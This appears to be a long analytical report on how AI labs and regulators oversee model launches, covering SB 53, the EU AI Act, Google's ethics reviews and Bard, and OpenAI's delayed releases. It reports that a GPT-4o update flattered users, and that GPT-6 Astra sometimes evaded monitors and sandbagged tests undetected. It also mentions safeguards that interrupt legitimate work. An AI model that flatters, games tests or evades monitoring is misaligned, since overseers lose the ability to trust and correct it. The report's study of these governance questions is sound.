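Labs can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring severe risks, give enough resources to the people responsible, and arrange independent assurance for the board. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable, though each lab sets its own criteria in its framework.

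Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. These powers apply from August 2026. They also give the Commission more latitude than California's attorney general to challenge a framework that is too lax.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test a month after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting on its own to deceive people or sabotage safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

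OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests, and experts including its Safety Advisory Group, had found that this model could not. But it also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and had relied on substitute measures. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

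California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint has no publicly known outcome. Even a successful case would have punished OpenAI for a launch that had already happened. The dispute also shows that laws of this kind give labs a reason to keep their safety rules vague, since a lab is easier to prosecute for breaking a precise rule than one whose meaning it can dispute. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law requires little more than a voluntary plan of the lab's choice and honesty about following it.

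### Who can ask, delay or forbid

The Federal Trade Commission could become another outside check. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC cannot refuse a launch, but a settlement with an AI lab could require safety reviews before releases, like Facebook's privacy reviews.

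The table leaves out OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, which protect an internal committee's power.

| Legal basis | Who acts | What they can ask for | Can they delay a launch? | Can they forbid one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Early access to a model | Only if the lab agrees | No |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A license before foreign nationals get access | Yes, if the courts accept that access is an export | In practice yes, with the same legal doubt |
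| SB 53 | California attorney general | Compliance with the lab's published framework | No | No, but the lab may face penalties |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York Department of Financial Services | A published framework and safety reports | No | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Evidence about severe risks | It can ask for restrictions and fine a refusal | It can ask for withdrawal and fine a refusal |
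| Consumer-protection law | Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | No | Only if a later order or settlement allows it |

### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

Both labs want Congress to replace the improvised arrangements of June with a law, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to refuse a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The lab would decide whether to launch, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could launch without penalty.

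Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, proposing a testing system modeled on aviation's. Under it, the government could block a model that failed or reverse its release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Amodei also called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days after the framework came out, the government used a power of this kind against Anthropic without any of those protections.

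In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would give the government less power over AI launches. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

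Suppose an evaluator finds inconclusive evidence, a week before a launch, that a model could help someone attack a power grid. Under OpenAI's plan, the lab could launch and explain its decision publicly. Under Anthropic's June framework, the government could refuse to allow the launch if the model had failed the required tests. Under the leaked bill, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent, and inconclusive evidence would hardly support that claim. The bill therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop a launch, as Zuckerberg did with the surgery filters.

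Under OpenAI's deadline, a launch could go ahead if the regulator did not object in time, as new drugs could under the 1938 drug law. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI's review would matter only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to keep up with every release. The institute also warns against overriding state laws before the federal tests exist, since that could leave neither in force.

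### Speed, favoritism and China

A lab could partly answer OpenAI's objection to delay by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but someone then has to decide which defenders get it.

That choice could be abused. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly grants its own party early access before an election and denies it to the other. The think tank leans left and distrusts this president, but the free-market James Madison Institute also predicts that any such choke point will become a tool of political power.

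In June there was already some reason to suspect the administration of acting from spite. It was fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and it reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove spite, since Amazon's report was real and concerned an Anthropic model. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a judge would make such a motive easier to detect. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict models, provided there is disclosure and court review.

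The remaining objection is about foreign competition. In May, Trump dropped an earlier draft of his order hours before a signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Interruptions of 13 and 19 days are unlikely to decide that race. The greater commercial damage may come from foreign customers who hesitate to depend on a model that the US government can switch off overnight.

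### Effects on safety staff inside the labs

Outside rules can make executives take their safety staff more seriously. OpenAI's defense over GPT-5.3-Codex rested partly on its Safety Advisory Group's judgment. If the group had warned against the release and executives had overridden it, that could have become damaging evidence against OpenAI in court. A public finding by CAISI would also help safety staff, because an employee who shared CAISI's concerns could cite the finding when arguing with an executive.

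The same legal importance also puts pressure on the staff, because a company that needs its experts to confirm that it followed the rules has a reason to prefer experts who will do so. Whistleblower protection covers retaliation against people who report a danger, but does little for someone who is never appointed to the group.

Direct government control can sideline internal reviewers. In June, cabinet secretaries and chief executives negotiated over releases that the labs had already assessed through their own safety processes. The order against Anthropic also applied to its foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that a control on model weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

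After the dispute, however, Anthropic promised to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators before major releases. This could give those employees regular contact with officials outside the company, which Boeing's representatives mostly lacked. The rules for those meetings will determine whether employees can raise doubts that Anthropic would prefer to keep private, and its public commitments do not include a right to do so.

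## Whether a review survives when leaders want to launch: Google's AI Principles

Google owns YouTube, one of the largest social platforms, and develops frontier models. It set up an ethics review for its AI products in 2018, five years before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework. The review's record covers the years before and after ChatGPT's release, so it is a good test of whether a safety review keeps its authority when executives badly want to launch. Google's reviewers could refuse a product, but senior executives made the final decision in the hardest cases.

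### The 2018 principles and the review built on them

The AI Principles began with seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and protecting privacy. They then listed four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy. Three were weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The fourth was anything likely to cause overall harm, but Google could proceed with a risky technology if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Most disputes over ordinary products presumably came under this balancing test or the seven aims, where a reviewer could seldom win just by citing the text.

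A central Responsible Innovation team applied the principles. It started with half a dozen full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), and brought in ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and user researchers, some of them part-time. Some parts of the company, including cloud computing and health, set up their own review committees.

Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes the review process as it worked in 2022. A team could consult experts while designing a product, then request a formal review before launch. Reviewers rated how badly people might suffer if the product failed. They consulted specialists in fields such as security and fairness, and applied earlier decisions as precedents, which Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares to case law. They could approve the product, approve it with conditions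 or refuse it. One common condition was further testing by people from varied backgrounds.

The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior executives from product, research and business, handled disputes and precedent-setting cases. It also made the final decision on anything that might affect several parts of the company. Its members knew the commercial cost of a refusal, and many of them ran the businesses that would bear it.

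The process depended heavily on teams asking for a review. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023, according to Futurism, that reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside delicate areas such as biometrics. Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was building for China, was an early case of a project that was not reviewed. Business Insider found that it had not gone through the new process and was not among the roughly 100 projects in Google's first account of the reviews. Google had announced no plans to release Dragonfly, so a review might still have come later. By then, though, a separate internal check, prompted by concerns about the privacy of the data behind it, had reportedly brought the project close to a halt.

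On the scale of powers, the review was a veto that executives could override. It covered only products submitted to it, so it was weaker than a mandatory review for teams that never requested one.

### Products that reviewers stopped or changed

In 2018 the reviewers at Google Cloud proposed not offering a general-purpose facial recognition tool until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. The executive council agreed, despite the potential business. Google Cloud later built a much narrower tool for recognizing celebrities, which also needed the council's approval before release.

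A year later, Cloud's product committee considered AI for judging people's creditworthiness. It concluded that a product built with the data and methods of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race, and rejected the idea. The committee looked again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion. A separate committee that reviewed custom projects rejected many such proposals that year. Cloud then stopped developing custom credit-scoring systems until it could reduce the risks.

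The committee for custom projects had four members, all senior executives, and all four had to agree on every decision. One doubtful member could therefore block a deal, or at least force it up to a higher level. Because this power belonged to executives, the credit-scoring refusals are good evidence that some of Google's leaders would give up business on ethical grounds, but weaker evidence that safety staff could have made them do so.

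Reviewers had a more direct effect on Parti and Imagen, two models that make pictures from written descriptions. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that reviewers saw a risk of deepfakes, violent images of people and pornography, so Google blocked the models from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models complained, particularly because other companies' models could generate people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that an existing classifier could recognize them. Because of that evidence, Google allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked photographic. It still did not release Imagen to the public, because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions with gender stereotypes.

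The Imagen dispute went as Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests a review should. Reviewers withheld approval until the people who wanted the feature produced evidence that others could check, then loosened one restriction and kept the rest. Competitors already offered similar tools, so the reviewers also resisted some commercial pressure.

Google published these cases itself, in reports meant to show that its process worked, and it had no reason to include reviews that executives ignored. Still, the examples are specific enough to show that the review had some force. None of the projects was essential to Google's main business. Credit scoring and facial recognition would have been new lines of business for Google Cloud, and Imagen was a research model.

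### The Bard risk assessment

Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, had to go through a review. In 2021 the executive council had decided that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review. This closed the gap that had let Dragonfly avoid review, at least for chatbots.

ChatGPT's success then made Google's leaders eager to release their own chatbot. According to 9to5Google, employees told Bloomberg that AI ethics staff had been instructed not to get in the way of generative AI tools or "try to kill" any of them. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Employees also said Bard had given scuba diving advice that could have killed anyone who followed it.

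The reviewers judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. In March, Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, overruled their risk evaluation, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an "experiment".

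An anonymous former employee made a more serious allegation in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, saying that the experts had told Google not to turn Bard on and that Gennai edited their responses before passing the product up to leadership.

Gennai gave a different account, saying that the decision was not solely hers and that she "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" before escalating the analysis to more senior people. In the reply that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted, Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its principles and that responsible AI was a top priority, but he did not address the alleged override.

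These accounts could both be true. Gennai could have added risks to the document and also removed or softened the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready. If she kept that conclusion, executives knowingly launched against the reviewers' advice, as the process allowed, but if she removed it, they may not have known they were overriding anyone. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version executives received would show which happened, but Google does not appear to have published either.

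The decision to launch was easier to defend than the way Google reportedly reached it, because Google could change or withdraw a chatbot quickly and users could see that Bard was a trial. Gennai told staff in a meeting that on fairness, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. No chatbot could have been perfect, so some compromise was inevitable, but the number means little without an agreed way to measure fairness. SiliconANGLE thought it unfair to single out Google when chatbots from OpenAI and Microsoft also produced outright falsehoods. That is a version of the marginal-risk argument that triggers extra scrutiny under Anthropic's policy.

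Bard and Imagen went through the same process within about a year of each other, with different results. The products themselves may partly explain this, since a convincing fake photograph of a real person can do more harm than a wrong answer. The commercial stakes also differed greatly. A rival chatbot could take users from Google's search engine, whereas few customers would have left because Google held back an image model.

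### What a review without a veto could do

The review seems to have influenced executives most when they were undecided or had little to lose by waiting. It gave them reasons, conditions and precedents, and it could keep a product off the market for years. But executives wanted to launch Bard and had a lot to lose by waiting. The 2021 rule ensured that someone would examine the chatbot before launch, but they could still decide how to respond to the findings. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who now runs the Signal Foundation, told Bloomberg that ethics would not work unless it could "take precedence over profit and growth".

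Giving the Responsible Innovation team a formal veto might not have changed the outcome, because the team's head would presumably have held the veto and, according to Bloomberg, had overruled the reviewers. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg had to reject the ban on surgery filters himself. An override inside the safety team is harder to see because no product executive has to overrule anyone.

A less demanding protection would be a rule that the reviewers' own conclusion must reach the decision-makers with nothing removed. Anthropic's policy similarly sends employees' comments to the board and the trust. A rule like this at Google would not have stopped Bard's launch, but it would have shown who took responsibility for it. Under its privacy order, Meta cannot remove compliance officers from that role without the consent of independent directors. A head of review with similar protection would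 find it easier to pass on an unwelcome conclusion.

### The Responsible Innovation team after Bard

Google had moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022 so that one office could oversee AI across the company, and called the move a milestone. The team had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including Bard's, according to Best of AI's summary of Wired's reporting. If two people worked on each review, team members averaged at least 33 reviews that year, or about one every week and a half. That is enough time to question a product team about a minor feature, but not to test a new chatbot thoroughly.

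In January 2024 Gennai left her post, and Google broke up the team. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported the changes, citing four people who knew about them. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that about 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety, part of the global affairs division. Gennai was expected to leave the company soon.

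A spokesperson said that the change would strengthen responsible innovation and bring it "to the center of trust and safety efforts." That may be true, since trust and safety was a much larger department and had experience enforcing rules on real products. But Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain* noted that it was unclear who would handle the reviews, and that Google had not told some employees. A company strengthening its reviews would probably decide who would handle them before moving the reviewers.

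Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced another move that April in *Building for our AI future*. The responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also promised more money for testing in trust and safety. Google therefore had some specialists beside the people who built its models and others in a central department, which could have combined good knowledge of the models with some independence.

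### The 2025 revision of the principles

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list of technologies it would not pursue from its AI Principles page. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the new page with screenshots of the old one. Google now promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

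The revision weakened one of the few arguments a reviewer could make without weighing costs and benefits. Before the revision, someone who objected to a surveillance tool could ask whether the tool was on the list, and the team that wanted it had to show that it was not. Now the objector has to show that the planned oversight is not "appropriate", which an executive can easily dispute.

Google (2025) explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018, used every day by billions of people. This is a reasonable point about the old wording, which barred weapons partly by their "principal purpose". A general model has no such purpose, since a customer can use the same one to translate letters or to choose targets. But Google could have barred particular uses instead of deleting the bans. It also argued that democracies should lead in AI development. In a letter to Pichai released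 by Senator Markey's office (2025), the signatories wrote that Google seemed to be reversing a key promise. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

Researcher Alex Turner later tried to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he took his case to senior people, including Jeff Dean, a key figure in Google's AI work from the start, and proposed a framework that nobody evaluated. Google signed the deal. Turner is a critic explaining his resignation, and a military contract is not a product launch. But Cloud's committees had once considered proposals of this kind, whereas Turner spent his effort looking for an executive who might listen.

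### Who reviews launches now

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum now approves new models, and several groups review the products built on them. Product review used to be the job of one small team with its own name and leader. The change may suit a company that puts AI into nearly everything it sells, but outsiders now have a harder time finding out who approved a particular product.

In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs from early September. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Global affairs also runs Google's lobbying and public policy. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Google refused some requests to transfer to research groups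 that were staying in DeepMind. These points come from *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) added that staff feared the move would make it harder to identify cybersecurity threats in new models.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Two years earlier, it had wanted its responsible AI teams closer to the models. Both arrangements have benefits, but moving a team closer to one group usually moves it further from another.

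The change could make the testers more or less independent. They no longer report to the leaders of the lab that wants to release the model, which should make it easier to give those leaders bad news. But a division that lobbies governments has its own reasons to dislike an alarming test result, because a regulator might see it. The testers also need early access to models that another division controls. DeepMind's leadership changed at the same time, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases than Demis Hassabis, the lab's founder. The testers therefore have to build a working relationship with DeepMind's leaders from outside the lab.

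### Telling a reorganization from a demotion

Companies nearly always call such moves reorganizations, as Meta and OpenAI did when they broke up safety teams, while the staff who lose out often call them demotions. Evidence of what happened to the reviewers' access, their route to decision-makers and the results of their reviews would be more useful for judging who is right than an organization chart.

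| Evidence | Points to a reorganization | Points to a demotion | What is public about Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Reviewers see the same models as early as before | Access comes later or covers less | Staff predicted a narrower view of Gemini in 2026 |
| Route to the people who decide | Reviewers' conclusions arrive in their own words | Someone else summarizes or edits them | Accounts of Bard conflict |
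| Launches without a review | No more common than before | More common | No known figures |
| Refusals and conditions | Similar for similar products | Fewer, although the products are as risky | More than 500 reviews in 2023, with no known count of refusals |
| People and money | Both move with the work | Specialists leave and nobody replaces them | About 90% of the Responsible Innovation team moved together in 2024, without its head |

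A fall in refusals is weak evidence by itself, since product teams may have stopped proposing what they expect reviewers to reject. It would be better to compare decisions about one kind of product before and after the change. If reviewers blocked an image generator in 2022 and approved a similar one in 2025, Google should be able to identify the safeguards that led to the different decision.

The public evidence on the 2024 change is mixed. Most of the team stayed together, which suggests a reorganization, but what happened to its leadership and the confusion over who would do the reviews suggest a demotion. The 2026 move is more concerning because staff predicted they would lose visibility into the models they test, though so far this is only a prediction. It will have been wrong if the team still receives Gemini models early enough to delay a release, and sometimes does delay one that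 executives want.

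## Whether labs have delayed or stopped launches for safety

AI labs have delayed several launches for safety since 2025, mostly because their executives chose to. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has also formally asked for a delay twice. No safety body at a frontier lab is publicly known to have permanently stopped a model that the chief executive wanted to release. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because its executives and directors had to testify under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit and nobody has obtained similar testimony from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

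### GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo

Two early disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft used to jointly review powerful models. The disputes involved different models and decisions, though journalists sometimes conflate them.

In late 2022, Microsoft let people in India use a version of GPT-4 through Bing before the joint board had evaluated it. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users had apparently used Bing's chatbot months before it became notorious in February 2023 for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the joint board reviewed, so the review probably came after the Indian test had begun.

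Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. One of them learned of it from an employee after a board meeting Altman had attended, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized by Windows Central. That winter, Altman also told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

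Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the version tested in India posed no huge risk. She objected to the test because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Mowshowitz took the test more seriously, arguing in *OpenAI #12* that its results had entered the data used to train later models and may have affected those models permanently.

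The Indian test was one of the warning signs that led the board to fire Altman in November 2023. Dismissal would have been a severe penalty for letting a partner skip a review, but he returned within days and the directors who opposed him left. Mowshowitz also concluded that the board fired Altman for misleading people, not over a disagreement about AI safety. The episode therefore probably did little to discourage anyone from skipping a review.

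The second dispute began in 2023 and concerned GPT-4 Turbo. In a video deposition played at the Musk trial in May 2026, former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the joint board. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Accounts conflict on whether the joint board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). AI Directory, a weaker source, reported that Murati had made sure the model went through the board. If she did, the review took place because one executive checked what she had been told. The jury rejected Musk's suit without having to decide which account was right.

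Ilya Sutskever had made the same accusation against Altman in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023. But the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that his screenshots on this point came from Murati, that he never asked the lawyer concerned, and that he didn't know whether the board had reviewed the model. His memo therefore doesn't independently corroborate her testimony. Murati has since founded a competing company, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss her as an old enemy.

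### A fixed date for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model to go through the new Preparedness Framework. They invited employees to a launch party before the framework's evaluations had started. Testers fitted them into one week, despite complaints from staff. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Washington Post.

A member of the Preparedness team gave the Post a more favorable account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

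The fallback plan gave the testers some power, because a bad result would have changed which model the public received. It also made a bad result less disruptive for the company, so leaders had less reason to resist acting on one. But it protected users only from dangers that a hurried test could find. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose advice was supposed to inform the decision, that the group would have little time to analyze the results.

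Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, and there is no sign that the rushed testing missed a catastrophic danger. OpenAI said it had not cut corners and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. It promised to allow more time in future. The case is mainly evidence that in 2024 the safety tests had to fit the launch date, rather than determining it as they would in a strong review.

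### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, although some of its testers had doubts about it. The doubts were justified, because the update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI explained the mistake a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, its standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the update in an experiment liked it. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers and later called this the wrong decision, without saying who had made it.

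Most people like flattery, so an experiment that measures whether users like a model will tend to count flattery as a benefit. Meta's short experiments put its safety staff at a similar disadvantage. OpenAI's testers could offer only an impression, which is not "hard" evidence in Aghion and Tirole's terms, and the company's process at the time did not give impressions enough weight to stop a launch.

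OpenAI said it would now treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment rather than a measurement. This could give testers significant new power, since flattery is not among the severe risks that the Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI has not published a case in which a tester's impression delayed an update, which makes the change harder to judge.

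### Delays that executives chose

In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, to allow for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He pointed out that nobody can take back weights once they are public. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) described the delay as indefinite. It lasted about three and a half weeks, until OpenAI published the models on August 5.

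Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker could do with the weights. SAG concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. It is unclear how much of that work was done during the extra weeks. OpenAI had already postponed the model once, so ordinary lateness may explain some of the second delay.

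Waiting probably cost OpenAI little revenue, because it was giving the weights away. The benefit of waiting was unusually large, since a mistake would have been permanent. Even a chief executive who cared mostly about profit might have made this choice, so the delay is weak evidence of how much influence safety staff had.

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic kept models of that class restricted for about two months, until it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch (*OpenAI slows release of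 Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

Anthropic's executives appear to have made the decision to restrict the model. No public account suggests that the board, the trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer had to overrule anyone. Anthropic lost two months of general sales of its best model, although it has not said how much money that was. It also gained publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore probably genuine, even if announcing it also benefited the company.

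### GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented delay began on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. The company said it would expand its tests and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. An official said OpenAI had told the White House voluntarily, whereas the government had intervened over GPT-5.6.

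OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted a major one on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, it released the model to a limited set of organizations. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

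OpenAI made substantial changes before the release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

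According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also added automatic monitoring for misbehavior whenever outside users had Astra use tools, at a "significant compute cost". A model like Astra now has to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. OpenAI calls the evaluation "blocking", so it should work as a veto on internal use, but the overview doesn't name the people who can waive it.

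After the delay, Astra was still harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI called this decline in monitorability serious but released the model, partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor when nobody had told it to misbehave. Someone with a veto could reasonably have asked for a longer delay, but nothing OpenAI has published indicates whether SAG or the SSC did.

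OpenAI has not attributed the Astra delay to any person or committee. The framework makes the chief executive responsible for the final decision, so the delay was probably his choice, under a rule that would have made an immediate launch hard to defend. Outsiders also cannot tell how long Astra was delayed in total, because OpenAI had not set a release date before August 7. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra was released, which gives some idea of the pressure not to wait.

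### The committee's two formal delays

Only one safety body at a frontier lab has publicly said that it delayed launches. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified on May 12, 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", Lopatto and Field reported. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, published more of the transcript. In it, Kolter added that the committee had on many other occasions asked for information or data before its "final review", which had also caused delays. He said there had been no pushback.

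This testimony is the best evidence that someone other than OpenAI's executives can delay a launch in practice. Kolter was under oath, and he gave a specific number that OpenAI could have contradicted. If a request for data can delay a model because the committee has not finished its final review, then at least some launches wait for the committee's answer, even though OpenAI's published framework does not require them to.

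The word "requested" leaves some doubt, because executives can turn down a request. But the committee has the power to halt a release, so its requests were probably more than suggestions. There was no pushback, perhaps because the delays were short, the concerns were obviously right, or the executives knew they would lose an argument. A delay that the committee enforced over the chief executive's objections would be much stronger evidence of a veto.

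Kolter's published testimony does not identify the models involved in the two delays, and the length of each delay, the changes it led to and its cost are not public. Neither delay can be Astra's, because Kolter testified three months before OpenAI announced that one. One of them may be the open-weight model's delay. If the committee asked for it, the decision Altman announced was not entirely his.

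### The dated record

| Date | Launch | Who decided | Delay | What changed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft | None; the test came before the review | Nothing known | None |
| 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Disputed | None known | Disputed whether a review took place | None known |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI's leaders | None; one week of tests | Some features held back | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for evaluators |
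| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | OpenAI, nobody named | None; withdrawal began after three days | Return to the earlier version | A public reversal |
| July 2025 | Open-weight model | Altman, as far as is public | About three and a half weeks | More safety tests | Probably little revenue |
| By May 2026 | Two unnamed models | The SSC | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's executives, apparently | About two months before general release of a similar model | Stronger safeguards | Lost sales, no figure |
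| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, nobody named | 27 days from announcement to first release | Better refusals, more monitoring, limited cyber access | Extra computing and interruptions for users |

All four failures happened before May 2025, and every delay with a known date came later. This may be because safety review gained power at the labs. But the models also became more dangerous over the same period, and governments and the press paid closer attention, so executives would have had more reasons to delay a launch in 2026 than in 2023 even if no one's authority had changed.

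The SSC may have imposed two of the delays on executives, which would be evidence of the committee's power. Executives chose the other delays and could have decided to launch instead. Those delays reflect their judgment and show that leaders will sometimes give something up for safety, as Facebook's did when they restricted political advertising around the 2020 election.

Safety staff may still have strongly influenced the delays that executives chose. An executive who postpones a model on SAG's advice will often announce the decision as the company's own, so the public record looks the same as if the chief executive had decided alone.

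### Why few refusals are hard to interpret

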